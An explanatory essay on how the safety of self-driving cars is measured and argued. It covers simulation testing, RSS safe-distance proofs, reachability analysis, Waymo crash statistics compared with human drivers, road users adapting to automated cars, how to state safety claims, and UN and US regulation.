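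Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated vehicles to find safety-critical moments. Most recorded steps are uneventful, as in GigaFlow's training, so the researchers removed those that had no bearing on safety and joined up the rest. The network then learned only from critical moments. Michigan Engineering (2023) reports that this produces more rare events in less testing time, at a much lower cost. The researchers also tested a real car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with simulated traffic. The method made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times as efficient, which would shorten a test of 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

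The result is still a failure rate under the assumed traffic model. In the merging example, the weight of 0.0002 is based on one driver in 10,000 being unyielding. If the real share is one in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and its narrow confidence interval doesn't reflect this because it covers only sampling error. If the model gives zero probability to drivers speeding up to close a gap, the weight for such a driver is zero, so a crash found in testing with that driver would add nothing to the estimated rate.

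*TeraSim* (2025) tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic and measured 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, or one every 240 miles. The planner received the true positions of all objects, so perception errors played no part. The paper reports that this crash rate is about 2,000 times the human rate of 1.86 per million miles. That human rate is close to the 1.9 reported crashes per million miles in Kalra and Paddock, so it probably leaves out minor unreported collisions that a simulator would count. The planner clearly does badly in this traffic, but whether it would crash 2,000 times as often as a human on a real road depends on how closely the simulated drivers resemble real ones.

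### A provably safe distance

A proof avoids counting rare events. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye published in 2017. The rules define safe distances and the proper response when a distance becomes unsafe. If all road users follow the rules, they don't collide, and a car that follows the rules should never be to blame for a crash.

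The simplest rule covers one car following another. At worst, the front car brakes at its maximum rate, b_max, from speed v_f and stops after v_f²/(2b_max) metres. The rear car, at speed v_r, needs a response time ρ before it brakes. It might be accelerating at up to a_max during that time, and afterwards it brakes at a rate of at least b_min. The safe distance is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's:

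d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² + (v_r + a_max·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, d is zero. Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the response time is half a second, a_max is 2 metres per second squared, b_min is 5 and b_max is 8. The rear car must then stay 12.5 + 0.25 + 67.6 − 39.1, or about 41 metres, behind.

A developer can put this rule between a learned policy and the car's controls. The policy controls the car while the gap is larger than d. When the gap shrinks to d, the rule takes over and brakes within the response time. The proof assumes nothing about the policy, so it holds however well or badly the network was trained. The resulting bound covers a class of opponents, and the ego car won't rear-end any driver in that class.

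The class consists of drivers who brake no harder than b_max. If the driver ahead brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, a car following at exactly the safe distance hits the stopped car at 8.8 metres per second, or 32 km/h. If the road is wet and the following car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, it hits at 11.6 metres per second. Faulty sensors can also break the guarantee, for example by measuring a 35-metre gap as 45 metres.

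Another car may also cut in so closely that the gap is already unsafe. RSS requires the ego car to respond properly, and holds the driver who cut in responsible for any crash. A car that follows RSS perfectly is guaranteed not to be at fault, but it can still have a high failure rate in deployment among reckless drivers if that rate counts every collision.

More cautious assumptions enlarge the class but make the car harder to use. Setting b_max to 10 increases the safe distance from 41 to 49 metres. Even with the original numbers, a car merging between two others at the same speed needs 41 metres in front and, if the driver behind has the same limits, 41 metres behind. In dense traffic, it may wait a long time for a gap of more than 80 metres. The driver behind may also break the assumptions by speeding up for longer than the response time to close the gap.

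### Every place another car could be

Reachability analysis applies to more situations than two cars in a lane. The developer sets limits on how hard other road users can brake, accelerate and turn. A program then computes every position each of them could reach, and the ego car may make only manoeuvres that avoid all those positions.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at 3 could be anywhere from 24 to 46 metres past its starting point after two seconds, and anywhere from 25 to 104 metres past it after four. If the ego car had to keep clear of every position the other car could reach during the whole journey, it could hardly move. Planners therefore check only the next short manoeuvre and an emergency stop in a safe place after it. The car makes that stop unless the planner finds a new safe manoeuvre before the current one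 ends.

A related method works backwards from a collision to find every state from which some permitted opponent could force one, whatever the ego car does. This solves the minimax problem for the chosen limits, but the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables. A grid with 100 points for each of four variables, such as a car's two position coordinates, speed and heading, has 100 million states. Adding a second car with four more variables raises this to 10¹⁶.

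A proof of either kind gives a deployment rate only after somebody measures how often its assumptions fail. If they fail in a fraction ε of episodes and the proof excludes failures in all the others, then

F(π, ν) ≤ ε

The developer then counts violations of the proof's assumptions, which is easier than counting failures. If the proof assumes that no driver brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared, recordings of ordinary traffic can show how often drivers do, before the automated car has driven at all. If nobody does so in 100,000 independent episodes, the rule of three puts the rate of this violation below 0.003% with 95% confidence. Each of the other assumptions needs its own measurement, and the recordings don't show how people drive around an automated car.

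### Crashes on public roads

Estimating a failure rate from the crash records of a fleet in use requires no traffic model, because the cars drive among real road users. Waymo (2026) published the newest figures on 24 September. They cover the 271.3 million miles that its taxis had driven without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of June 2026.

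| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | −95% |

The intervals in the table are based on the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages, about 183, 80 and 3. Waymo counts every crash of the given severity, regardless of who was at fault.

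With only three serious crashes, the upper end of the interval for their rate is 14 times the lower end, but it is still less than a sixth of the benchmark. The data therefore provide strong evidence for a relative claim about serious crashes but only a rough absolute rate. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. It has driven less than half of the 580 million miles that, by the calculation above, a car with 80% fewer deaths would need.

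The figure of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is an absolute estimate of the crash rate in deployment, for those cities and that period. It covers surface streets but not freeways, in places with little snow. It also averages over many versions of the software, weighted toward the newest because the fleet has grown, so it is not strictly the rate of the policy Waymo runs today. Human drivers may also change how they treat these cars, which could change the rate.

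"Safer than humans" is a relative claim, so it depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Waymo bases its human benchmark on police reports from the areas where it operates, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. In San Francisco, the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's rate is 0.67, which is 90% lower. In Los Angeles, the benchmark is 2.49 and Waymo's rate is 0.86, which is 65% lower. Waymo's rate differs much less between the two cities than the human rate does.

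The injury benchmark also includes the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and the overall reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo didn't correct the airbag or serious-injury benchmarks this way, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

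*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports a similar result using a different method. It draws on federal reports of crashes between 2021 and 2024. Companies must report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read the descriptions and kept only the crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

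The reduction varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars drove into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles drove into the back of them only 40% less often. A car has less control over the second kind of crash, which depends largely on the driver behind. The study found a cyclist crash rate 19% higher than the human one, but this estimate is based on only three crashes, and its interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's larger and newer data set shows 86% fewer crashes in which a cyclist or someone else was injured.

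Almost half of the Waymo vehicles in the 64 crashes were empty, so part of the reduction in injuries came from having fewer people to hurt, not from better driving. Teoh and colleagues also note that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it doesn't make a car "safe". A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but Waymo says nobody has good figures for how many miles such people drive. Teoh and colleagues add that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

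### Three million simulated kilometres

Sisask and colleagues cite GigaFlow's 17.5 years of driving between incidents as a distance of more than 3 million simulated kilometres per collision or departure from the road. This is about 0.54 incidents per million miles, compared with 0.67 injury crashes for Waymo and 1.9 reported crashes for American drivers. On these numbers alone, the simulated policy might seem the safest of the three.

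The simulator did compute those kilometres, but the other drivers were copies of the policy. The policy's collisions among IDM cars in Waymax suggest how much the choice of other drivers matters. If each Waymax scene lasted about nine seconds, the policy collided about once every 35 minutes. Counting only the five collisions that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blamed on the policy, the interval is 22 hours, still thousands of times shorter than 17.5 years. Some of this difference must come from the tests' different roads and situations. Neither test establishes how long the policy would drive among human drivers before colliding.

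The figure also applies to only one trained network. Sisask and colleagues trained two policies in a broadly similar way, but with a different map and networks about a tenth of the size. On three CARLA benchmarks, their policies' driving scores were between 17 and 30 out of 100, while GigaFlow's were between 92 and 99. A developer who copies the method would have to measure the new policy's failure rate separately.

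## When other road users adapt to the deployed policy

The failure rates considered so far treat the deployment distribution ν as fixed while the developer changes the policy. But people on a road learn what a car will do, and if a car always brakes for anyone who steps out, more people may step out. The deployment distribution then depends on the policy, so we can write it as ν(π), and the failure rate to estimate is

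F(π, ν(π))

Replacing policy A with policy B changes this rate in two ways:

F(B, ν(B)) − F(A, ν(A)) = [F(B, ν(A)) − F(A, ν(A))] + [F(B, ν(B)) − F(B, ν(A))]

The first bracket is the difference between the policies among people who are used to A, and a developer can estimate it before release. The second is the effect of people adapting to B, which doesn't appear in any recording of traffic around A. An attacker trained against B gives some idea of how bad adaptation could get, but most people adapt to save time, not to cause a crash.

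### The crossing game

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) models a pedestrian and a car meeting at a crossing as a version of the game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first and both lose badly if neither gives way. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball explains that pedestrians today usually let cars go first, even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. A car that is sure to stop removes this fear, as long as it has enough distance to brake.

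The following payoffs are invented and given in seconds, with the pedestrian's first and the car's second. A collision is as bad for each side as losing a million seconds, or about 12 days.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 0, −10 | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | −10, −10 | −10, 0 |

The pedestrian loses 10 seconds by waiting, whatever the car does. If q is the probability that the car fails to stop, the pedestrian loses 1,000,000q seconds on average by crossing, so crossing is the better choice when q is below 1 in 100,000. If the car always yields, q is zero and the pedestrian has no reason to wait.

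Suppose human drivers fail to stop for one in 50,000 people who step out in front of them. The risk of a collision then amounts to an average loss of 20 seconds per crossing, so most people wait, but 5% are in a hurry and cross anyway. A million encounters produce 50,000 crossings and one collision. Automated cars then replace the human drivers and fail to stop for only one person in 200,000. The average loss falls to 5 seconds per crossing, and 80% of people cross. A million encounters now produce 800,000 crossings and four collisions.

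Each crossing is four times as safe, but people cross 16 times as often, so collisions are four times as common. A developer who tested the automated car with pedestrians who had not yet adapted would have predicted 0.25 collisions per million encounters, a 75% reduction. A much safer car that failed to stop for only one person in 10 million would avoid this problem, with only 0.1 collisions per million encounters even if everyone crossed.

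In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Michieli and Badia (2018) simulated a similar game between a cyclist and a car. Collisions became rarer as the share of automated cars rose, as expected, because the automated cars in the model always stop. Collisions were more common at lower speeds because people had less to lose and crossed more often. In a version with only automated cars, a fine for crossing out of turn made waiting the cyclist's best choice.

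Real people may not behave this way. They first have to recognise that a car is automated. Millard-Ball's analysis assumes that they do, and The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* discusses this assumption. People also don't calculate like the players in a game-theoretic model. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* reports that the behaviour of 32 driver-pedestrian pairs in linked simulators did not match the Nash equilibrium.

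### Retraining on the new traffic

If people adapt, the developer can record their new behaviour and retrain the policy on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studied when this works. It calls a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. A model's performative risk, the counterpart of F(π, ν(π)), is its average loss on the data that appear after its release.

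Each round of retraining finds the best model for the data that the previous model produced. If this process settles, it reaches a stable point, a model that is already the best one for its own data. Another model may still have a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the prediction. In one case, a model that predicts a chance of 0.5 + θ makes the true chance 0.6 + 0.25θ. Retraining moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.6, then 0.625, then 0.631, until it settles at 0.633, where it equals the true chance. The average squared error is then 0.232. Predicting 0.7 would make the true chance 0.65, so the prediction would be wrong, but the error would fall to 0.230 because the coin would be more predictable.

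The crossing game has the same feature. If a car always yields, everyone crosses, and yielding is then the car's best choice, so retraining would not change the policy. But the car loses 10 seconds in each encounter. If everyone knew that the car never yields, they would wait, and the car would lose no time. That policy is also stable, and it gives the car a higher payoff.

Never yielding is also a dangerous policy to release, because some people will step out anyway. With these payoffs, it becomes worse than always yielding once more than one pedestrian in 100,000 steps out. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) makes the same point with a family at a crossing. The car does best in the equilibrium where it keeps its speed and the family waits, but that equilibrium quickly becomes disastrous if the family might cross.

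Retraining can also go round in circles. A policy that forces its way into gaps may teach drivers to block it, as in the merging example, and a retrained policy that waits may teach them to relax again. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple case in which the best model alternates between two values for ever. They prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If the loss meets a further condition, the stable point is also close to the best model when ε is small. Neural-network driving policies don't generally satisfy the curvature condition, and nobody knows ε for traffic.

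Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, propose minimising the performative risk directly, because stable points can be far from optimal. To do this, a driving developer would have to learn how people respond to policies other than the current one, which could mean trying those policies on public roads.

### How drivers treat automated cars

The evidence on whether people adapt is thin, and much of it comes from simulators. The largest field comparison here is *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026). It uses nine-second recordings from Waymo's cars to compare 706 cases of a driver cutting in front of the Waymo with 3,172 of a driver cutting in front of a nearby human-driven car. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymo and 9.57 metres for the human-driven cars. The difference was almost as large among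 cars travelling at similar speeds.

| Gap when cutting in | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Over 10 m | 32.0% | 48.2% |

The shorter median gap doesn't necessarily mean more danger, because the very shortest gaps were rarer in front of the Waymo. If a cut-in under 5 metres is more than about four times as dangerous as one between 5 and 10 metres, the Waymo faces the safer mix of cut-ins. The typical driver who cut in front of the Waymo was also going 6.9 km/h faster, so the gap was growing.

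The study also can't show that drivers were exploiting the car. Alhuraish and colleagues point out that the Waymo keeps a larger distance from the car ahead, which may itself create room for short cut-ins. The recordings also don't follow individual drivers over time. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared the data set with independent recordings from Phoenix and warned that models fitted only to the Waymo data may understate how varied and risky real driving is.

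Other results are mixed. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites studies in which people followed automated cars more closely than human-driven ones, and another study that attributes drivers' reactions to their trust in the technology rather than to how the car drives. *Artificial Intelligence in Traffic Systems* (2024) describes a study in which people left similar safety margins when turning in front of either kind of car, although they felt more confident with the automated ones. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of an automated car than of a human-driven one, but moderate and defensive drivers were not, so an average over all drivers could hide the effect.

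Researchers can observe people learning only over repeated encounters. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator each met an automated car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car was programmed to slow them down, for example by merging in front of them, on the assumption that they would always respond in the same way. By the end, the online participants yielded significantly less often on the highway and at the intersection. They had rarely yielded at the roundabout to begin with, and the change there was not significant. The simulator drivers made more progress in all three settings.

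These participants had practised beforehand, so they were probably not just getting better at the simulator. But they risked only points. The experiment also had no human-driven car for comparison, so they may have been learning to deal with a pushy driver of any kind.

### How pedestrians treat automated cars

Pedestrians often seem to act either more cautiously around automated cars or no differently than around ordinary ones. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) summarises three real-world studies that used a car made to look driverless. In two, people crossed in much the same way as in front of an ordinary car, and in the third they felt less comfortable. *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (2020) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which people waited longer before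 crossing when automated cars were present.

*Wait or cross?* (2026) lists two studies with mixed findings on crossing in front of automated cars. In virtual reality, 30 younger and 30 older people hesitated in front of automated cars. But they accepted shorter gaps when an automated car gave way in the near lane while ordinary cars were approaching in the far lane, where the automated car's caution could not protect them. In an Australian questionnaire, 493 people expressed a stronger intention to make risky crossings in front of automated cars than in front of human-driven ones, though stated intentions are weak evidence of behaviour.

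Most of these studies measure how people treat an unfamiliar machine. Someone who hesitates in front of a driverless car at first may step out confidently after encountering many of them, so the null results don't rule out later adaptation.

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) had 27 people each cross the path of a real vehicle 20 times. The vehicle sometimes slowed down and sometimes kept going, and pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts. This figure is weak evidence about ordinary streets, because the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and the study had no human driver for comparison. A safety operator had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without one there.

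### Cars that became more assertive

Operators also change their policies in response to traffic. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product director, as saying the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick says this is necessary for expanding in San Francisco because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. According to an interview broadcast by KRWG (2025), Waymo says it still designs the cars to respect the rules of the road.

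This isn't evidence that people had been exploiting the cars, since a passive car can hold up traffic without anyone taking advantage of it. But people who adapted to the old policy now meet a different one, and habits that used to be safe may be less safe now. The Journal describes a pedestrian who was surprised when a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it.

### Measuring adaptation

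A fleet's crash rate reflects any adaptation by other road users so far, but serious crashes are too rare to reveal a change quickly. Developers can instead measure common behaviour that leads to crashes, such as how closely drivers cut in and how often pedestrians step into the road.

Releasing the cars in stages makes it possible to separate other road users' adaptation from other changes. A developer can use human-driven cars with the same sensors to record traffic in several similar districts, then release the automated cars in some of the districts and keep recording in all of them. Companies already expand city by city. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo operates in 15 American cities. In California, Waymo needs regulators to approve changes to its operating area.

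Suppose 50% of the drivers who cut in front of the automated cars leave less than 10 metres in the first month, and 58% do so a year later. In the comparison districts, the share in front of human-driven cars rises from 50% to 52%. The estimated adaptation is 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, the developer needs about 3,100 independent cut-ins in each group of districts in each period.

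The comparison works best if the developer chooses at random which districts go first. Otherwise, the cars may start in districts where driving habits were already changing. Drivers also travel between districts and read the news, so people in the comparison districts may adapt too, or people may already have expectations about the cars on the first day. Either effect would make the estimate too small. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the more general problem of detecting when a model's predictions have changed a stream of data.

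The developer also needs a rule for when to test the policy again. If the policy failed in testing at half the promised rate, the promise holds as long as no situation becomes more than twice as common as in the test. The developer could therefore re-test when any monitored behaviour becomes 1.5 times as common, which leaves some room for sampling error but misses changes in behaviour that nobody measures. In the crossing example, where the share of people who step out rises from 5% to 80%, the developer would re-test when that share reached 7.5%.

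Developers should also test again after every software update. In a recall report published by NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, Waymo describes cars that drove past stopped school buses because the software had determined that the cars were in another vehicle's way. The feature for getting out of the way already existed, but the fault appeared only with a release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what others would do. After an update like this, the developer has to measure failures and other people's behaviour immediately, while people still expect the old policy, and again months later, when they have had time to get used to the new one.

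## Writing a safety claim and judging one

After training a policy, testing it against unfamiliar drivers and trying to break it, a developer can make several claims about it. The table lists six, roughly from easiest to hardest to support. B is the new policy, A is the baseline, and c is a number the developer chooses in advance.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| B fails less often than A against the training opponents | Both failure rates in the same episodes, from several training runs of each policy |
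| B fails less often than A against other types of opponent | The same comparison, with types that nobody used to train, tune or select a policy |
| No attacker with a stated budget made B fail in more than a share c of episodes | Several attackers trained against the frozen policy, with their access, permitted moves and effort |
| B's failure rate is below c in a named traffic model | Enough independent episodes to bring the upper end of the confidence interval below c |
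| B's failure rate is below c on named roads | Crash records from those roads, or evidence that the traffic model matches them, plus checks for changes in how people behave |
| B's failure rate is at most c against every opponent in a named class | A proof, plus evidence that the car's brakes and sensors meet its assumptions |

A claim further down the table can be less informative about crash rates on the road. Suppose a developer proves that B never hits anyone who stays in lane and brakes no harder than 8 metres per second squared, which is a claim of the last kind with c equal to zero. If one merge in 50 involves somebody who breaks these limits, the proof still allows a crash rate of up to 2%. Another developer has no proof but has recorded five crashes in 100,000 merges on the same roads. The 95% upper bound from those records is about 0.01%, nearly 200 times lower.

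However, an agent with a good crash record could still fail often against a hostile opponent. KataGo was already superhuman at Go when an attacker beat it in 97% of games. The absolute claims also don't imply that B is better than A. If both fail in fewer than 0.1% of merges, A may still fail half as often as B.

Some of the claims follow from others. For example, a bound over a class also covers any traffic model or attacker within that class. A parked car could meet such a bound, so all six claims also need a figure for progress.

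### Rewriting a claim

In the matrix that Nie and colleagues measured, policies trained against CAT, the generator of plausible attack paths, collided less often than policies trained only with recorded traffic. A press release might describe this as "CAT training makes driving safer". The same data allow a more precise claim:

1. Name the comparator, which is a policy trained only with recorded traffic. This matters because a policy trained against hand-written attacks had fewer collisions in recorded traffic than the CAT-trained one, 13% against 18%.
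2. Replace "safer" with the outcome and the opponents. The CAT-trained policy collides less often under CAT's attacks.
3. Give both rates, 29.8% and 45.4%. Readers can now see that the better policy still collides in almost a third of these episodes.
4. Add the spread, about five percentage points for each policy, and the size of the test, 70 scenes.
5. Add a column of the matrix in which the gain shrinks. Under hand-written attacks, the rates are 38.9% and 46.1%.

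The finished claim is:

> In simulation, on 70 recorded scenes held out from training, a policy trained against CAT's attacks collided in 29.8% (± 5.0) of episodes under those attacks. A policy trained only with recorded traffic collided in 45.4% (± 5.1) under the same attacks. Under hand-written attacks, which neither policy had trained with, the rates were 38.9% (± 4.4) and 46.1% (± 4.6), respectively.

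This is too long for a headline. A shorter version could be "CAT training cut simulated collisions by 34% under its own attacks and by 16% under hand-written ones". The shorter version leaves out the absolute rates, so the next sentence should state them.

The rewritten claim still gives a good reason to prefer CAT to training on recorded traffic alone, because the CAT-trained policy had the lower collision rate in all four columns of the matrix. The evidence is weakest for ordinary driving, because the gap in recorded traffic is five points, no larger than the CAT-trained policy's spread. A larger test could confirm or remove that gap.

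### A checklist for readers

Readers can check other people's claims for the same details.

| Look for | What a gap can hide |
|---|---|
| Comparator | A weak or badly tuned baseline |
| Source of the test opponents | A policy that has adapted to one attacker, or that the developer selected because it did well in this test |
| Absolute failure rates | Two policies that both crash often, or that crash so rarely that a tiny change in traffic could reverse their order |
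| Severity and fault | Fewer but faster crashes, or crashes that the policy provokes but that count as another driver's fault |
| Progress | A car that avoids crashes by hardly moving |
| Training seeds | One lucky training run |
| Attacker's budget | An attack that ended before the attacker had learned anything |
| What would change the conclusion | A result that depends on one choice, such as how much weight each opponent gets in an average |

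A safety claim that omits information may still be true, and a reader can sometimes estimate how much the omission matters. For example, a developer might report that a new policy has half as many collisions per episode as the old one, but not how far each policy travels. If the new policy covers only 60% of the old distance, collisions per kilometre have fallen by 17%, not 50%.

A reader needs to know both the total number of collisions and the number in which the policy was at fault. If the developer publishes only at-fault collisions, the count will leave out rear-end collisions caused by the policy braking hard for no reason, because most rules blame the driver behind. The total alone can also mislead, as it does in log replay, where the recorded vehicles can't react to the policy and may run into it.

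The last item in the table takes some calculation. In the invented cross-play matrix, B was the safer choice only if more than about 5% of drivers behaved like the training adversary. If a developer publishes that threshold, other people can compare it with a traffic survey of their own roads and work out which policy suits those roads, even if the developer never studied them.

### When a comparison is enough

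Developers mostly need relative claims in their daily work. To choose between two versions of a policy, they need to know which one fails less often against the opponents it will meet, but they don't need either version's exact failure rate.

A relative claim is also enough to catch regressions, which are faults introduced by a change to the software. Suppose a developer runs every version through the same 10,000 scenes. The old version fails in 200 of them and the new one in 230, because the new one fixes 100 of the old failures and adds 130 others. The increase of 30 has a standard error of about 15, so it is barely significant at the usual 95% level. The developer can examine the 130 new failures, which are all recorded, without knowing the failure rate on the road.

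Smaller regressions can go undetected and add up. An increase of 5%, or ten failures, would be well within the noise of this test. If every update raised the failure rate by 5%, the rate after 20 updates would be 2.7 times the original. Developers can guard against this by comparing each version with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor.

Deciding whether to release a car for the first time requires an absolute claim. If B fails half as often as A, but A was never fit for the road, B may not be fit either.

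Updating a car already in service is an intermediate case. If the old version has an acceptable crash rate on certain roads (an absolute claim), and the new version crashes no more often there (a relative claim), then the new version's rate is acceptable too. But the comparison must hold on those roads, not just in a simulator, and other road users may adapt to the new version. Releasing the update to part of the fleet first is therefore safer.

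### "Safer than a human driver"

One simple rule would be to release an automated car once it crashes less often than human drivers do. This is a relative claim, but it implies an absolute one wherever somebody has measured how often people crash. In the areas where Waymo operates, for example, the car would need to have fewer than 3.77 injury crashes per million miles.

The main argument for this rule is that if regulators insist on near-perfect cars, more people will die in the meantime because they will still travel with more dangerous human drivers. At the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, 100 billion miles of human driving lead to about 1,090 deaths. Cars with a 20% lower rate would prevent about 218 of them. If those cars could cover that distance every year, and regulators instead waited five years for a much better car, about 1,090 more people would die.

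This argument assumes that automated trips replace human-driven ones, but a trip that replaces a train journey may add risk. It also assumes that the regulator knows the car is 20% safer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that demonstrating this for deaths takes 11 billion miles of driving, so a release decision must rely on less serious crashes and other evidence.

The answer also depends on which human drivers the car is compared with. A car with three injury crashes per million miles would be 55% safer than Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco and 20% more dangerous than the one for Los Angeles. The average driver is also a fairly easy standard to beat, as Teoh and colleagues point out. If sober, attentive drivers crash half as often as the average, one who switched to a car that is 30% safer than average would be in 40% more crashes.

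An average can also hide a change in who gets hurt. Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians, while automated cars kill 40 people in cars and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 30%, but pedestrian deaths rise by half, and the pedestrians did not choose to use the new cars.

Some failures don't appear in crash rates. Smart Cities Dive reports that Representative Lori Trahan asked for more data on how unexpected stops affect emergency workers. She cited a blackout in San Francisco during which some Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but a single software fault can affect a whole fleet at once, as when Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses.

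A self-driving car should at least be safer than the average human driver, but that shouldn't be enough for release. A better rule would compare the car with attentive drivers, separately for each city and each type of road user. Without mileage figures for attentive drivers, developers would have to make part of this comparison scene by scene, for example by simulating how soon an attentive driver would brake for a car that cuts in.

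### What a safety case contains

Standards and new regulations increasingly call for a safety case. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. Under this definition, a developer can't simply claim that a policy is "safe" without saying where and for what use.

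UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, is UL's standard for building and evaluating safety arguments for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The current edition is the third, published in 2023. According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), older car standards cover faulty hardware and software and functional shortcomings, but are insufficient for highly automated cars. UL 4600 and ISO 5083 are meant to fill this gap.

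UL 4600 leaves the acceptable crash rate to the developer, so two companies can both follow it with very different values of c. UL calls the requirements necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects design teams to add to its lists of things to consider. A developer could add a test with newly trained attackers or leave it out, so readers of a safety case still need the checklist.

### The United Nations rules

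On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They also need an audited system for managing safety, simulators that meet credibility criteria, and continued monitoring once the cars are on the road. The simulator requirement addresses whether a failure rate measured in a traffic model holds on real roads, and monitoring can reveal whether people have adapted to the cars.

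"No unreasonable risk" is worded as an absolute claim but gives no number. In a meeting report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative explains that the drafts rely more on safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This avoids the problem that manufacturers can train their policies to pass fixed tests. It also leaves much to the judgement of whoever assesses the safety case.

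The comparison with a human driver is similarly open to interpretation. A proposed guidance text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the "competent and careful" driver as a general concept. Under it, manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept, taking national differences into account, and may use several methods, none presumed better than the others. If one manufacturer used crash statistics and another a simulated driver, their claims would be hard to compare.

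The two sets of rules have different legal effects. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that under one of them, the Global Technical Regulation, each country that has signed the relevant agreement starts its own process for putting some or all of the regulation into national law, and must give a reason if it can't.

The other is a UN Regulation for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified those countries that they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. The motoring federation FIA welcomed both sets of rules, but in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) it calls them a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

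### American federal rules

The United States voted for the UN rules, but as of early December 2026 it has no federal standard for how well an automated car must drive. Existing vehicle safety standards are mostly designed around human drivers (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Many recent proposals concern equipment, such as exempting cars without manual controls from rules on windscreen wipers. Carter (2026) describes the latest proposal, from late October, in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*.

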